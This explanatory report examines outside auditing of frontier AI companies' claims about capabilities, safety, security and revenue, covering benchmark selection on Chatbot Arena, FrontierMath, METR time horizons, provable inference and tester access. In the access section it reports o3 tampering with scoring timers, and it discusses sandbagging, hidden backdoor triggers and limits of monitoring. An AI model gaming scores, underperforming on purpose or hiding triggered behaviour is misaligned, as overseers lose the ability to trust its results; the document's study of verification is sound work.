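# Independent audit of AI companies' technical claims and finances: what outside review has and has not achieved

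## What is an outside audit, and which claims by AI companies need one?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make public claims about how their new models score on tests, how dangerous those models might be, how well they are protected against theft, and how fast sales are growing. Customers, investors and governments act on these claims and mostly have to take them on trust. Other industries address this problem with outside audits, in which someone with no stake in the result examines a claim against agreed rules and signs an opinion on it. Outsiders have begun to examine AI companies too, but seldom in a form that an accountant would recognise as an audit.

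How much an AI developer must publish about its finances depends on who owns its shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and its market value reached $1.8 trillion after the first day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. Meta is a listed company and Google belongs to one, Alphabet, so their investors see the accounts of a large advertising business that includes an AI developer. SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, is part of a rocket and satellite company that planned its own stock-market debut for June 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reported that month.

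OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. In June 2026 it sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a confidential draft of its registration documents for a public share sale. A confidential filing lets a company prepare a listing without releasing financial statements or risk disclosures, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*. In November, when a reporter asked about profitability, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said it would not be appropriate to discuss the company's numbers, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*.

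### The financial audit as a model

A company's managers prepare its accounts, which report its revenue, costs and debt. The SEC's *All About Auditors* (2002) defines an auditor as an independent certified public accountant who examines those accounts. The auditor traces a sample of sales back to contracts, asks the bank to confirm balances, and tests whether the company's own controls would catch a mistake. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the accounts as a whole present the company fairly under a fixed set of accounting rules, called GAAP in the United States. Investors can rely on that opinion without seeing the contracts or bank letters themselves.

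Under *AS 1000* (2024), the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditors of listed companies, management is responsible for the accounts and the auditor for the opinion on them. The auditor may not assume that managers are honest or that they are dishonest. An auditor who cannot gather enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the audit.

Accountants also apply the same procedure to matters other than past accounts. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international standard for such work, is the obvious text to consult on what a proper audit of an AI safety claim would involve. Any engagement under it has at least three parties: the one responsible for what is being examined, the practitioner who examines it, and the users who will rely on the result.

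Four terms from this world matter for everything that follows.

- Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence that a statement is free of material error, and the practitioner expresses it as a positive opinion.
- Limited assurance rests on fewer procedures, and the practitioner reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material error.
- Materiality is the threshold for errors that count: under the PCAOB's *AS 2105*, which follows the US Supreme Court, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the total mix of information.
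- Independence means that the auditor is impartial in fact and also looks impartial to a reasonable investor who knows all the circumstances.

Reasonable and limited assurance differ more than their names suggest. An accountant giving reasonable assurance says the accounts are fair. One giving limited assurance says only that they saw nothing to make them think otherwise, which is partly a claim about how hard they looked. For past accounts, accountants call the reasonable kind an audit and the limited kind a review, according to the study site Masomo Msingi's copy of the international rules, *International Framework for Assurance Engagements*.

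### Looser words in AI

People who work on AI use these terms more loosely. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example, by giving it a hundred programming problems and counting how many it solves. The result is a measurement that can serve as evidence in an audit, as a bank's letter does in a financial audit, but it is not an auditor's opinion. A review is an outsider's written judgement of a company's own report, and it is usually narrower than an audit. Assurance is how much confidence the outsider's conclusion justifies, given what that person was able to see and do.

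Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outsiders with deep access to a developer's private information to verify its safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. They grade the resulting confidence on four "AI Assurance Levels". They conclude that auditing in this sense did not exist at the end of 2025. In the same chapter, however, they count a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at the lowest level. Sabotage here is the danger that a model works against the people who run it. "Review" is the safer word, because the reviewers judged a document that Anthropic had written, and no outside body had set out what such a document must prove.

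The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, sorts outside work by purpose in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In a confirmation, outsiders check whether the developer's own tests were sound and support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they use their own methods to see whether the conclusions hold. In supplementation, the developer hires outsiders because it lacks the staff or expertise. Company reports label all three as third-party work, but supplementation is extra labour for the developer and gives a sceptical reader little reason to believe the result.

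Few organisations can do this work. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. Apollo Research tests models for deception and hidden scheming. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models, some of them before release. SecureBio, a nonprofit, studies whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a think tank and does not conduct audits itself. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 to promote audits and develop standards for them (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

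Some of the people arguing for audits would gain from them. AVERI's donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards and would like auditors to check compliance with them. Staff of METR and Apollo Research helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. The estimates of how much auditing the industry needs come largely from future suppliers and users of audits, though that is no reason to dismiss their argument.

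### Four kinds of claim

**Capability.** Eadicicco and Duffy reported that OpenAI has introduced an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) that can write code and manage apps on a person's computer. Anyone with a subscription can see whether it does these things. How often it succeeds is harder to check, because that requires nearly the same model version, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum warns that small changes in wording can shift results. Even an exact repeat of a test will vary somewhat, since models do not give the same answer every time.

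Claims that a model *cannot* do something are even harder to verify. The Forum uses the example of a developer stating that its model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons. If testers fail to get such help from the model, it may lack the ability, or they may not have tried hard enough. Developers also base safety arguments on these claims, so a weak test undermines those arguments too.

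**Safety.** A safety claim concerns what will happen, with the company's safeguards in place, when people use a model or it acts by itself. Anthropic's sabotage report is an example. No single test settles such a claim, so a reviewer has to check every step from the test results to the conclusion and look for unstated assumptions. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways a reviewer can be right about what they examined but wrong about the company. For instance, a developer may run internal models with wider permissions than the public product, or change a filter the week after the test.

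**Security.** The main worry is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers' published policies address security, but Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies, and suspect that there are many more cases. Good protection on the public product is little evidence that the company stores its weights securely. However, there is already a trade of outside security checkers, the penetration testers whom companies pay to try to break in.

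In November 2026 OpenAI told investors that its revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter from the second, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. Outsiders can check this against press estimates, relayed by Asianet Newsable, that put OpenAI's total sales at $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. If business revenue doubled and nothing else shrank, business revenue was at most $3.3 billion in the second quarter. That is plausible, but the check is weak because the totals are unaudited too.

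AI companies also differ in what they count as revenue. The Hindustan Times notes that Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI leaves out the partner's share. If a customer pays $100 through a partner that keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 of revenue and OpenAI's gives $80, and neither method is dishonest.

| Claim | Current example | Who could check it | Evidence they would need |
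|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | OpenAI's agent can write code and manage apps | METR, the UK AI Security Institute, a skilled customer | The version on sale, prompts, scoring rules, tasks the developer has not seen |
| Safety | Anthropic's argument about the risk of sabotage | METR, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute; SecureBio for biological risks | Test results, a model with its safeguards switched off, incident records, staff interviews |
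| Security | Developers' policies on protecting their models | Penetration testers, security firms | Permission to attack internal systems, access logs, records of past breaches |
| Money | OpenAI's business revenue doubled in a quarter | A licensed accounting firm | Contracts, invoices, bank records, the rule for counting partner sales |

### Who writes the rules

The accounting firm in the last row has an advantage over everyone else in the table because it works under established rules. For listed companies, the audit regulator also registers audit firms, inspects them and can discipline them. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research have no comparable rulebook and no licence that a regulator could revoke.

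The standard, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, requires a practitioner to establish before accepting the work that the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. If suitable criteria are missing and the parties cannot fix that, the practitioner must ordinarily refuse to treat the job as an assurance engagement.

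A developer might claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, judged against its own safety framework, the published rules by which it tests models and limits their risks. Reliable criteria would lead different practitioners to reasonably consistent answers, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results inconsistent and hard to compare. The framework's neutrality is also doubtful, because the developer chose the thresholds. "They kind of write their own rules," Brundage told Kahn. Such frameworks are also incomplete, according to a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, which found that company policies fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, and social harms such as emotional dependence. Laws in California and New York and a European code of practice have started to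 add outside requirements.

In a financial audit, an error is material if it would change a reasonable investor's mind. There is also no agreement on how large an error in an AI safety report must be to matter, or whose mind it would have to change, given that most of the people exposed to the risk own no shares.

Settled rules don't guarantee reliable audits. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors, and Brundage and colleagues blame such failures on audit firms that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Fixing criteria for AI too early may also be a mistake, because models change quickly and last year's checklist may test for the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues worry about this and would let auditors define their own measures instead of accepting the company's. That would help with neutrality, but two auditors with different measures could reach opposite verdicts on the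 same model, and a reader would have no way to choose between them. For now, the gain in neutrality is probably worth that risk. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US audit regulator, which might in time bring the measures closer together.

A narrower kind of audit is already possible. The international standard allows a practitioner to examine one aspect of a subject if there are suitable criteria for that aspect, and it does not rule out criteria that the company designed itself, so long as the result does not mislead. An auditor could therefore establish whether a developer ran the tests that its framework requires before it released a model. That would be useful, but it would not show whether the tests were enough. It would also give developers a reason to keep their commitments vague, because an auditor could find a developer in breach of a precise commitment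 but could not properly test a promise to take "appropriate" care.

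## Can outsiders check a claimed capability?

Developers usually state a model's capability as the share of problems it solved in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Such a score is easier to check than a claim about safety, and outsiders now check scores fairly well for models on public sale. But a developer can report an accurate score and still mislead readers.

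### How a correct score misleads

The best-known problem is contamination, which happens when the test questions are in the training data. A model trained on a question and its answer may have memorised the answer. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark unaided and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. It gets all of that fifth right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 68%. An outsider who repeats the test will also get 68%, so repeating it does not expose the error. Testing the model on new questions or searching the training data would expose it, but developers seldom let anyone search the data.

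Luck distorts scores too. A model's answers vary from run to run, so if a developer runs a test ten times and publishes the best result, that score reflects luck as well as skill. Choosing the highest scorer among ten slightly different versions of a model has the same effect, though it is easier to justify because developers usually have several versions and must pick one.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance by wording prompts well, supplying tools, and allowing more time or attempts. If a developer spends weeks on this for its own model but runs a competitor's with default settings, the comparison mostly measures the difference in effort. When testing for dangerous abilities, developers are tempted to do less elicitation because they want a low score.

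A company can also pay for the test or see its questions in advance. This can affect the results even if nobody cheats, because engineers who know what a test looks like tend to design for it.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The clearest evidence on selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by Arena (formerly LMArena). A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model then finds the skill scores that best fit the votes. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

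Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the live site between January and March 2025 to identify the companies behind the anonymous entries. Just before it released its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private variants in the ranking, or 43 including a separate ranking for image tasks. Google had ten, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. A provider could look at its private scores and publish only the model it liked best.

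Choosing the highest score among 27 variants inflates the result even if all 27 are equally good. Each variant's score is its true skill plus some luck in the voters and prompts it drew, and that luck roughly follows a bell curve. Each variant has about a 97.4% chance of scoring less than 1.95 standard deviations above its true skill, so the chance that all 27 do is 0.974 to the 27th power, or about one half. The best score therefore has about an even chance of being at least 1.95 standard deviations too high, and its average excess is almost exactly two standard deviations. The average excess rises slowly with the number of variants, from 0.56 standard deviations for two to 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

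Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each plus or minus about 20 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, one standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high by chance. A 20-point lead means winning only slightly more contests, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

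The paper's simulations gave bigger effects, but they are its weakest part. In one place the gain is about 50 points from 20 variants, and in another it is about 100 points from ten. Those figures imply standard deviations of roughly 27 and 65 points, so they cannot describe the same set of models. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. The arithmetic above gives the same answer if luck has a standard deviation of about 5 points. The two sides agree on the mechanism but disagree about how much variants differ, which only the companies that built them know.

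LMArena also said, correctly, that the scores of the two identical copies lay within the margin of error, but a company exploits that margin when it picks the best of many variants. LMArena's better argument was that a ranking should help companies find their best model. If one variant really is better, new votes will confirm its score and the public will benefit, provided it gets that variant. The public did not get the Llama 4 variant that was ranked. Willison (2025) reproduced LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please human voters. LMArena then added the version Meta had released.

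Part of the dispute was over what counts as an open model. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models' share and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models whose weights anyone can download, which together come close to LMArena's number. The two sides also disagreed about whether access was fair. LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could enter as many as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they disclose this.

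Private testing also gives companies data to train on. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of text. When they raised the share of Arena data from none to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and human votes, which weakens that reply. They also found little gain on other tasks, so the extra training seems to have taught the model Arena voters' preferences more than general skill.

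The ranking's rules did change. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena marked a score based on votes from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes had arrived. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required a company that wanted a launch-day score for a model still in early release to confirm in writing that it would release the same model. Arena would remove a model that turned out to differ. The newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps these rules, and in it Arena promises a public list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues had asked for.

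Arena did not accept its critics' main demands, which were to publish every score and to cap the number of variants a company can test privately, perhaps at three. Companies may still test several variants and see the results in private. New votes will remove the luck from a winning variant's score, but readers still can't tell whether a listed model was the only variant tested or the best of 27.

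### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI reported a record score on it for its o3 model. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the funding, and Epoch then explained its terms.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it received only shortly before the o3 announcement.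 Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know OpenAI was paying for them.

OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, replying to the LessWrong post, said the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Such a promise is hard to enforce and, as Besiroglu worded it, covers only training. A company could keep it and still use the problems to choose between versions of a model, which would produce the same selection effect as on Arena. There is no evidence that OpenAI did so. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

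A holdout set is the right remedy, but 50 problems are too few to measure a model's score precisely. If a model solves a quarter of them, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. A test that size would expose a model that had memorised most of the other 250 problems, but it would probably not reveal a slight advantage. OpenAI was also to receive the 50 questions without the answers, which a company with enough mathematicians could work out.

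Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. It promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to publish both for every future benchmark.

### Independent scoring and time horizons

The simplest protection against selection and uneven elicitation is for an outsider to test every model in the same way. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, does this for models on sale. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the firm's Intelligence Index and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, though the comparison did not include another version, Muse Wonder Full. Independent scoring does little about contamination if the questions are public, and by itself it covers only what a company chooses to release.

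METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, goes further by writing some of its own tasks and keeping tasks private. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks uses the average time of those who succeed as its length. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

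p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *b* sets how steeply the curve falls, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the model's chance of success is one half. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long the model works. Models usually finish much faster than people.

METR adjusts prompts and tools on a small practice set and then scores the model on separate tasks, so the prompts and tools cannot be tuned to the test. Its staff also check suspicious runs for cheating, in which a model scores points without doing the task. METR publishes its code and data, which lets others check its work.

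Outsiders have found problems with METR's time horizon estimates, though the upward trend is much more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on LessWrong, reanalyzed the public data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, for AI, tasks hardly get harder between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply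 the horizon by ten.

As models have improved, their time horizons have also become harder to measure. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger task set with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. In May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

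By November METR had added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models were still getting better quickly at work relevant to AI research and development, but warned in the second half of the title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Timing experts on tasks that last days is slow and expensive. A deeper difficulty is that much valuable work has no automatic test like the one a computer can run to check whether a program works.

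METR has begun to try tasks whose results depend on human judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*, welcomed the change and said that much more work was needed. Results like these depend on the judges' taste, so another organisation could repeat the exercise and get a different answer. Claims that AI is speeding up a company's own research rest largely on work of this kind.

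Critics doubt that even the checkable tasks show much about ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, called the tasks contrived and the human sample small and biased. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cited internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles much shorter tasks than the METR chart suggests. METR concedes much of this, and says its two-hour tasks resemble what a new hire or freelancer without background knowledge could do in two hours. These criticisms are a problem for readers who treat the horizon as a forecast of job losses, but they matter less when it is used to check company claims, because someone outside the company set and marked the tasks.

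### Proofs that anyone can check

Outside checks can be much stronger in mathematics. Lean is a program that verifies proofs written out in full in its own language. It accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude used Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the work took 11 days and that the final proof contains 29,500 smaller theorems. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform Claude used, the proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Lean's main library of mathematics.

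Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* links to the full proof, which is 13 million lines long. Anyone with a large enough computer can check the proof by running Lean on it. A sceptic has to read only the statement of the theorem, to make sure that it is Fermat's Last Theorem, and the list of assumptions. Anthropic reports that the proof uses Lean's three standard axioms and has no gaps marked for later, and Lean can confirm both points. The sceptic still has to trust Lean itself, which Anthropic did not write.

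The checker can verify the proof without access to Claude, and the proof's correctness doesn't depend on how it was produced. Claude might have seen half of it in its training data, or Anthropic might have tried a thousand times and published the one success. Either would invalidate a benchmark score, but the theorem would still be proved. However, the file isn't enough to establish that Claude can produce such a proof in 11 days, because it contains no evidence of how much help people gave, what the attempt cost, or how often similar attempts fail.

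Few other claims come with such a certificate, because the claim has to be exact enough for a computer to test, and a single success has to be enough to establish it. Software comes close when it passes a good set of tests, but tests miss bugs. A claim that a model *usually* succeeds needs many trials, under conditions that the company doesn't control. A claim that a model *cannot* help make a weapon has no certificate, since one more attempt might always succeed. Most of what customers pay for, such as sound advice or a clear summary, has no exact definition that a computer could check.

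### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can extend this kind of checking to the narrow question of which model produced an answer. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* notes that a company could quietly serve a cheaper model to save money, or a more expensive one to improve its test results. An outside evaluator also cannot know whether the model it tested is the one customers get. Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that addresses this, in November 2026.

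A company can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's weights, which does not reveal the weights, and then supply a proof with each answer that a model with that fingerprint computed it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) took up about 19 megabytes, and a customer could check it in about 17 seconds on ordinary processors. Meta had entered a customised version of Maverick on Arena. If it had published a fingerprint of the version it released, answers from the customised one would have failed the check.

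Producing the proofs takes the most computation, 72 to 94 times as much as running the model normally. A rival system, *Sable* (2026), has larger proofs, about 135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens, and takes 19 seconds to check one on a single processor core. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is another design aimed at commercial services.

A valid proof does not show that the answer is true, that the model is safe, or that the company published the first answer it got rather than the best of twenty. The fingerprint identifies a set of numbers, so it helps an evaluator only if they tested a model with the same fingerprint.

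Small rounding differences can also break the exact match. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies produced with ordinary, slightly rounded arithmetic to the exact version that FlashProve checks, and none matched at every word. Looser matching is possible but guarantees less. Anthropic also warns that its paper, its formal proof and the code that runs may not agree. It has announced no plan to use FlashProve in its own products.

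## How much must an outsider see for its verdict to count?

The access an outsider needs depends on the claim. A paid account is enough to confirm that a model writes working programs. Checking that it cannot help build a weapon, or does not deceive the people it works for, requires versions of the model that the public never gets, its unedited reasoning, weeks of work, and sometimes access to the company's records and staff. In the first years of outside testing, companies provided little of this.

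### Testing before release, 2023 to 2025

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test early versions for the ability to seek power. The team, which later became METR, could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the team's own examples) and never had access to the final version. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had improvements, such as handling longer texts, that were relevant to the weaknesses the team had seen. It said a reliable judgement would require the testers to fine-tune the model themselves and test the final version.

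METR later said it had audited neither GPT-4 nor Claude, correcting people who had taken this for an audit. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected those findings to affect the release.

Governments joined in during 2024, when the US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested a version of OpenAI's o1 for biological, cyber and software skills before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). METR also tested o1, but an earlier version than the one OpenAI released. METR reported that the preview version did no better than the best public model it had tested, but that METR "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities. METR had seen what the model did in its own tests but could not say what a more skilled or patient user would get out of it.

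By April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, METR was getting somewhat more access. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, METR spent 15 days evaluating earlier versions of both models, and OpenAI shared some internal results and helped interpret them. METR caught o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. When asked to speed up a program for a graphics chip, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer.

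Two weeks were enough for METR to find something important, but not to be confident that it had seen the model's best performance. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" with only simple supporting software, and expected more effort to produce higher scores. A correction in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, a repost of the article, says METR did not mean that it had less time than with o1, although some readers had concluded that OpenAI was restricting METR's testing more than before.

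The Financial Times had reported that month that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* puts the time at six months for GPT-4 and sometimes under a week more recently. METR had 15 days with o3, so the report can't describe every tester's experience.

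Anthropic also gave outside testers little time, about a week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that with less than about three weeks, testers mostly run existing tests and find the obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun tests that broke.

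### What each kind of access reveals

Testers call access "black-box" if they can only send requests to a model and read its responses. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings, and "white-box" access gives a full view.

The public product is a poor place for testers to look for a model's hidden abilities. Filters and refusals mask what the model could do, limits on the number of requests can prevent testers from collecting a large enough sample, and any dangerous ability they find is already available to the public. But it is the best place to test how a company polices misuse. An attacker might split a cyberattack into harmless-looking requests across several accounts, and a tester with a special account can't find out whether the company would notice. These testers need ordinary accounts and, Brundage and colleagues suggest, some protection from being banned or sued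 for breaking the terms of use.

Testers who get an early copy of a model can find problems while the company still has time to fix them, as the British and American institutes have done. But that copy may differ from the model that goes on sale. Developers keep changing models up to release, and sometimes during the tests, which invalidates earlier results.

An early copy of a model will usually still refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal is no evidence that the model lacks the ability to fulfil them. Companies can therefore supply a "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how a panel of specialists used one to work through their own biological scenarios, and scored how much it would help people like themselves and how much it would help novices. Testers also need a version with safeguards,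 because they can't use the helpful-only one to check whether the public model's safeguards work. OpenAI gave both to its cybersecurity and biology testers for GPT-5.

Next, a tester can ask for the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers and that companies may show users only in summary. It can help the tester tell whether a model couldn't do a task or failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI let several organisations read it for GPT-5. Such access was still rare in January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, and companies that granted it tended to share fixed examples instead of the reasoning behind every test run. Written reasoning can also leave out what drove the answer, so a transcript with no sign of sandbagging doesn't rule it out.

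Fine-tuning reveals abilities that safety training has suppressed without removing. If a little extra training on suitable examples brings an ability back, the model had it all along, and a thief who stole the model could bring it back too. This matters most for models that customers can retrain themselves. But the right to fine-tune is of little use without the computers and staff to do it. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it did the hostile fine-tuning itself and asked outsiders to review the method over several weeks. OpenAI changed parts of the procedure at their suggestion, and published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected others. The review was useful, but the outsiders were judging experiments that OpenAI had run.

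Grey-box access can also include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 100,000 tries, a black-box tester will probably miss it, but a tester who can see the probabilities may be able to calculate the risk directly. White-box access adds the internal signals the model computes while producing an answer. It offers the best chance of finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger could send requests for years without finding it. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

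An outsider with internal documents can start to check the company as well as the model. Test logs and full evaluation reports show whether a published score was typical or the best of several, and release records show whether managers followed their own rules. But the company still chooses which documents to hand over, and a tester with one week will not have time to read many of them. The weakest form of disclosure is an assurance with no supporting documents, as in one 2025 evaluation where OpenAI told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

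Interviews help show whether people follow the written rules. A safety engineer may mention that a team skipped a review to meet a deadline, which no document would record. But staff may be loyal, badly informed or afraid, so their answers can be unreliable. Brundage and colleagues knew of one staff interview in all the pre-release testing they surveyed.

At the highest level of access, a reviewer uses the company's internal tools and looks things up without asking. Computing records are especially valuable because training a large model ties up many chips for a long time. A reviewer can compare what the chips could have done with the jobs the company has declared, and a large gap might mean an undisclosed training run. Small acts leave no such gap, and Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying a model's weights out on a USB stick. They also suggest placing auditors permanently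 inside companies, as regulators do at large banks and American nuclear plants. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given METR staff roughly this kind of access, and OpenAI has since agreed to embedded assessors.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester runs a model 1,000 times and it never misbehaves. If it misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect record is

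(1 − p)^1000

A model that fails 0.3% of the time would still pass all 1,000 runs about one time in twenty. At the usual 95% confidence, 1,000 clean runs therefore let the tester rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, but not lower ones. In general, *n* clean runs put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, which is known as the rule of three.

At a million runs a day, a failure rate of up to 0.3% means up to 3,000 failures daily, and the test can't distinguish that from none. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the tester would need three million clean runs, which would cost $3 million at even a dollar each. A run long enough to be realistic, with a model working for hours on someone's files, may cost far more.

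The calculation also assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of real use, which they rarely are. If a model misbehaves only in a rare situation the tester never thought of, a million clean runs will not reveal it.

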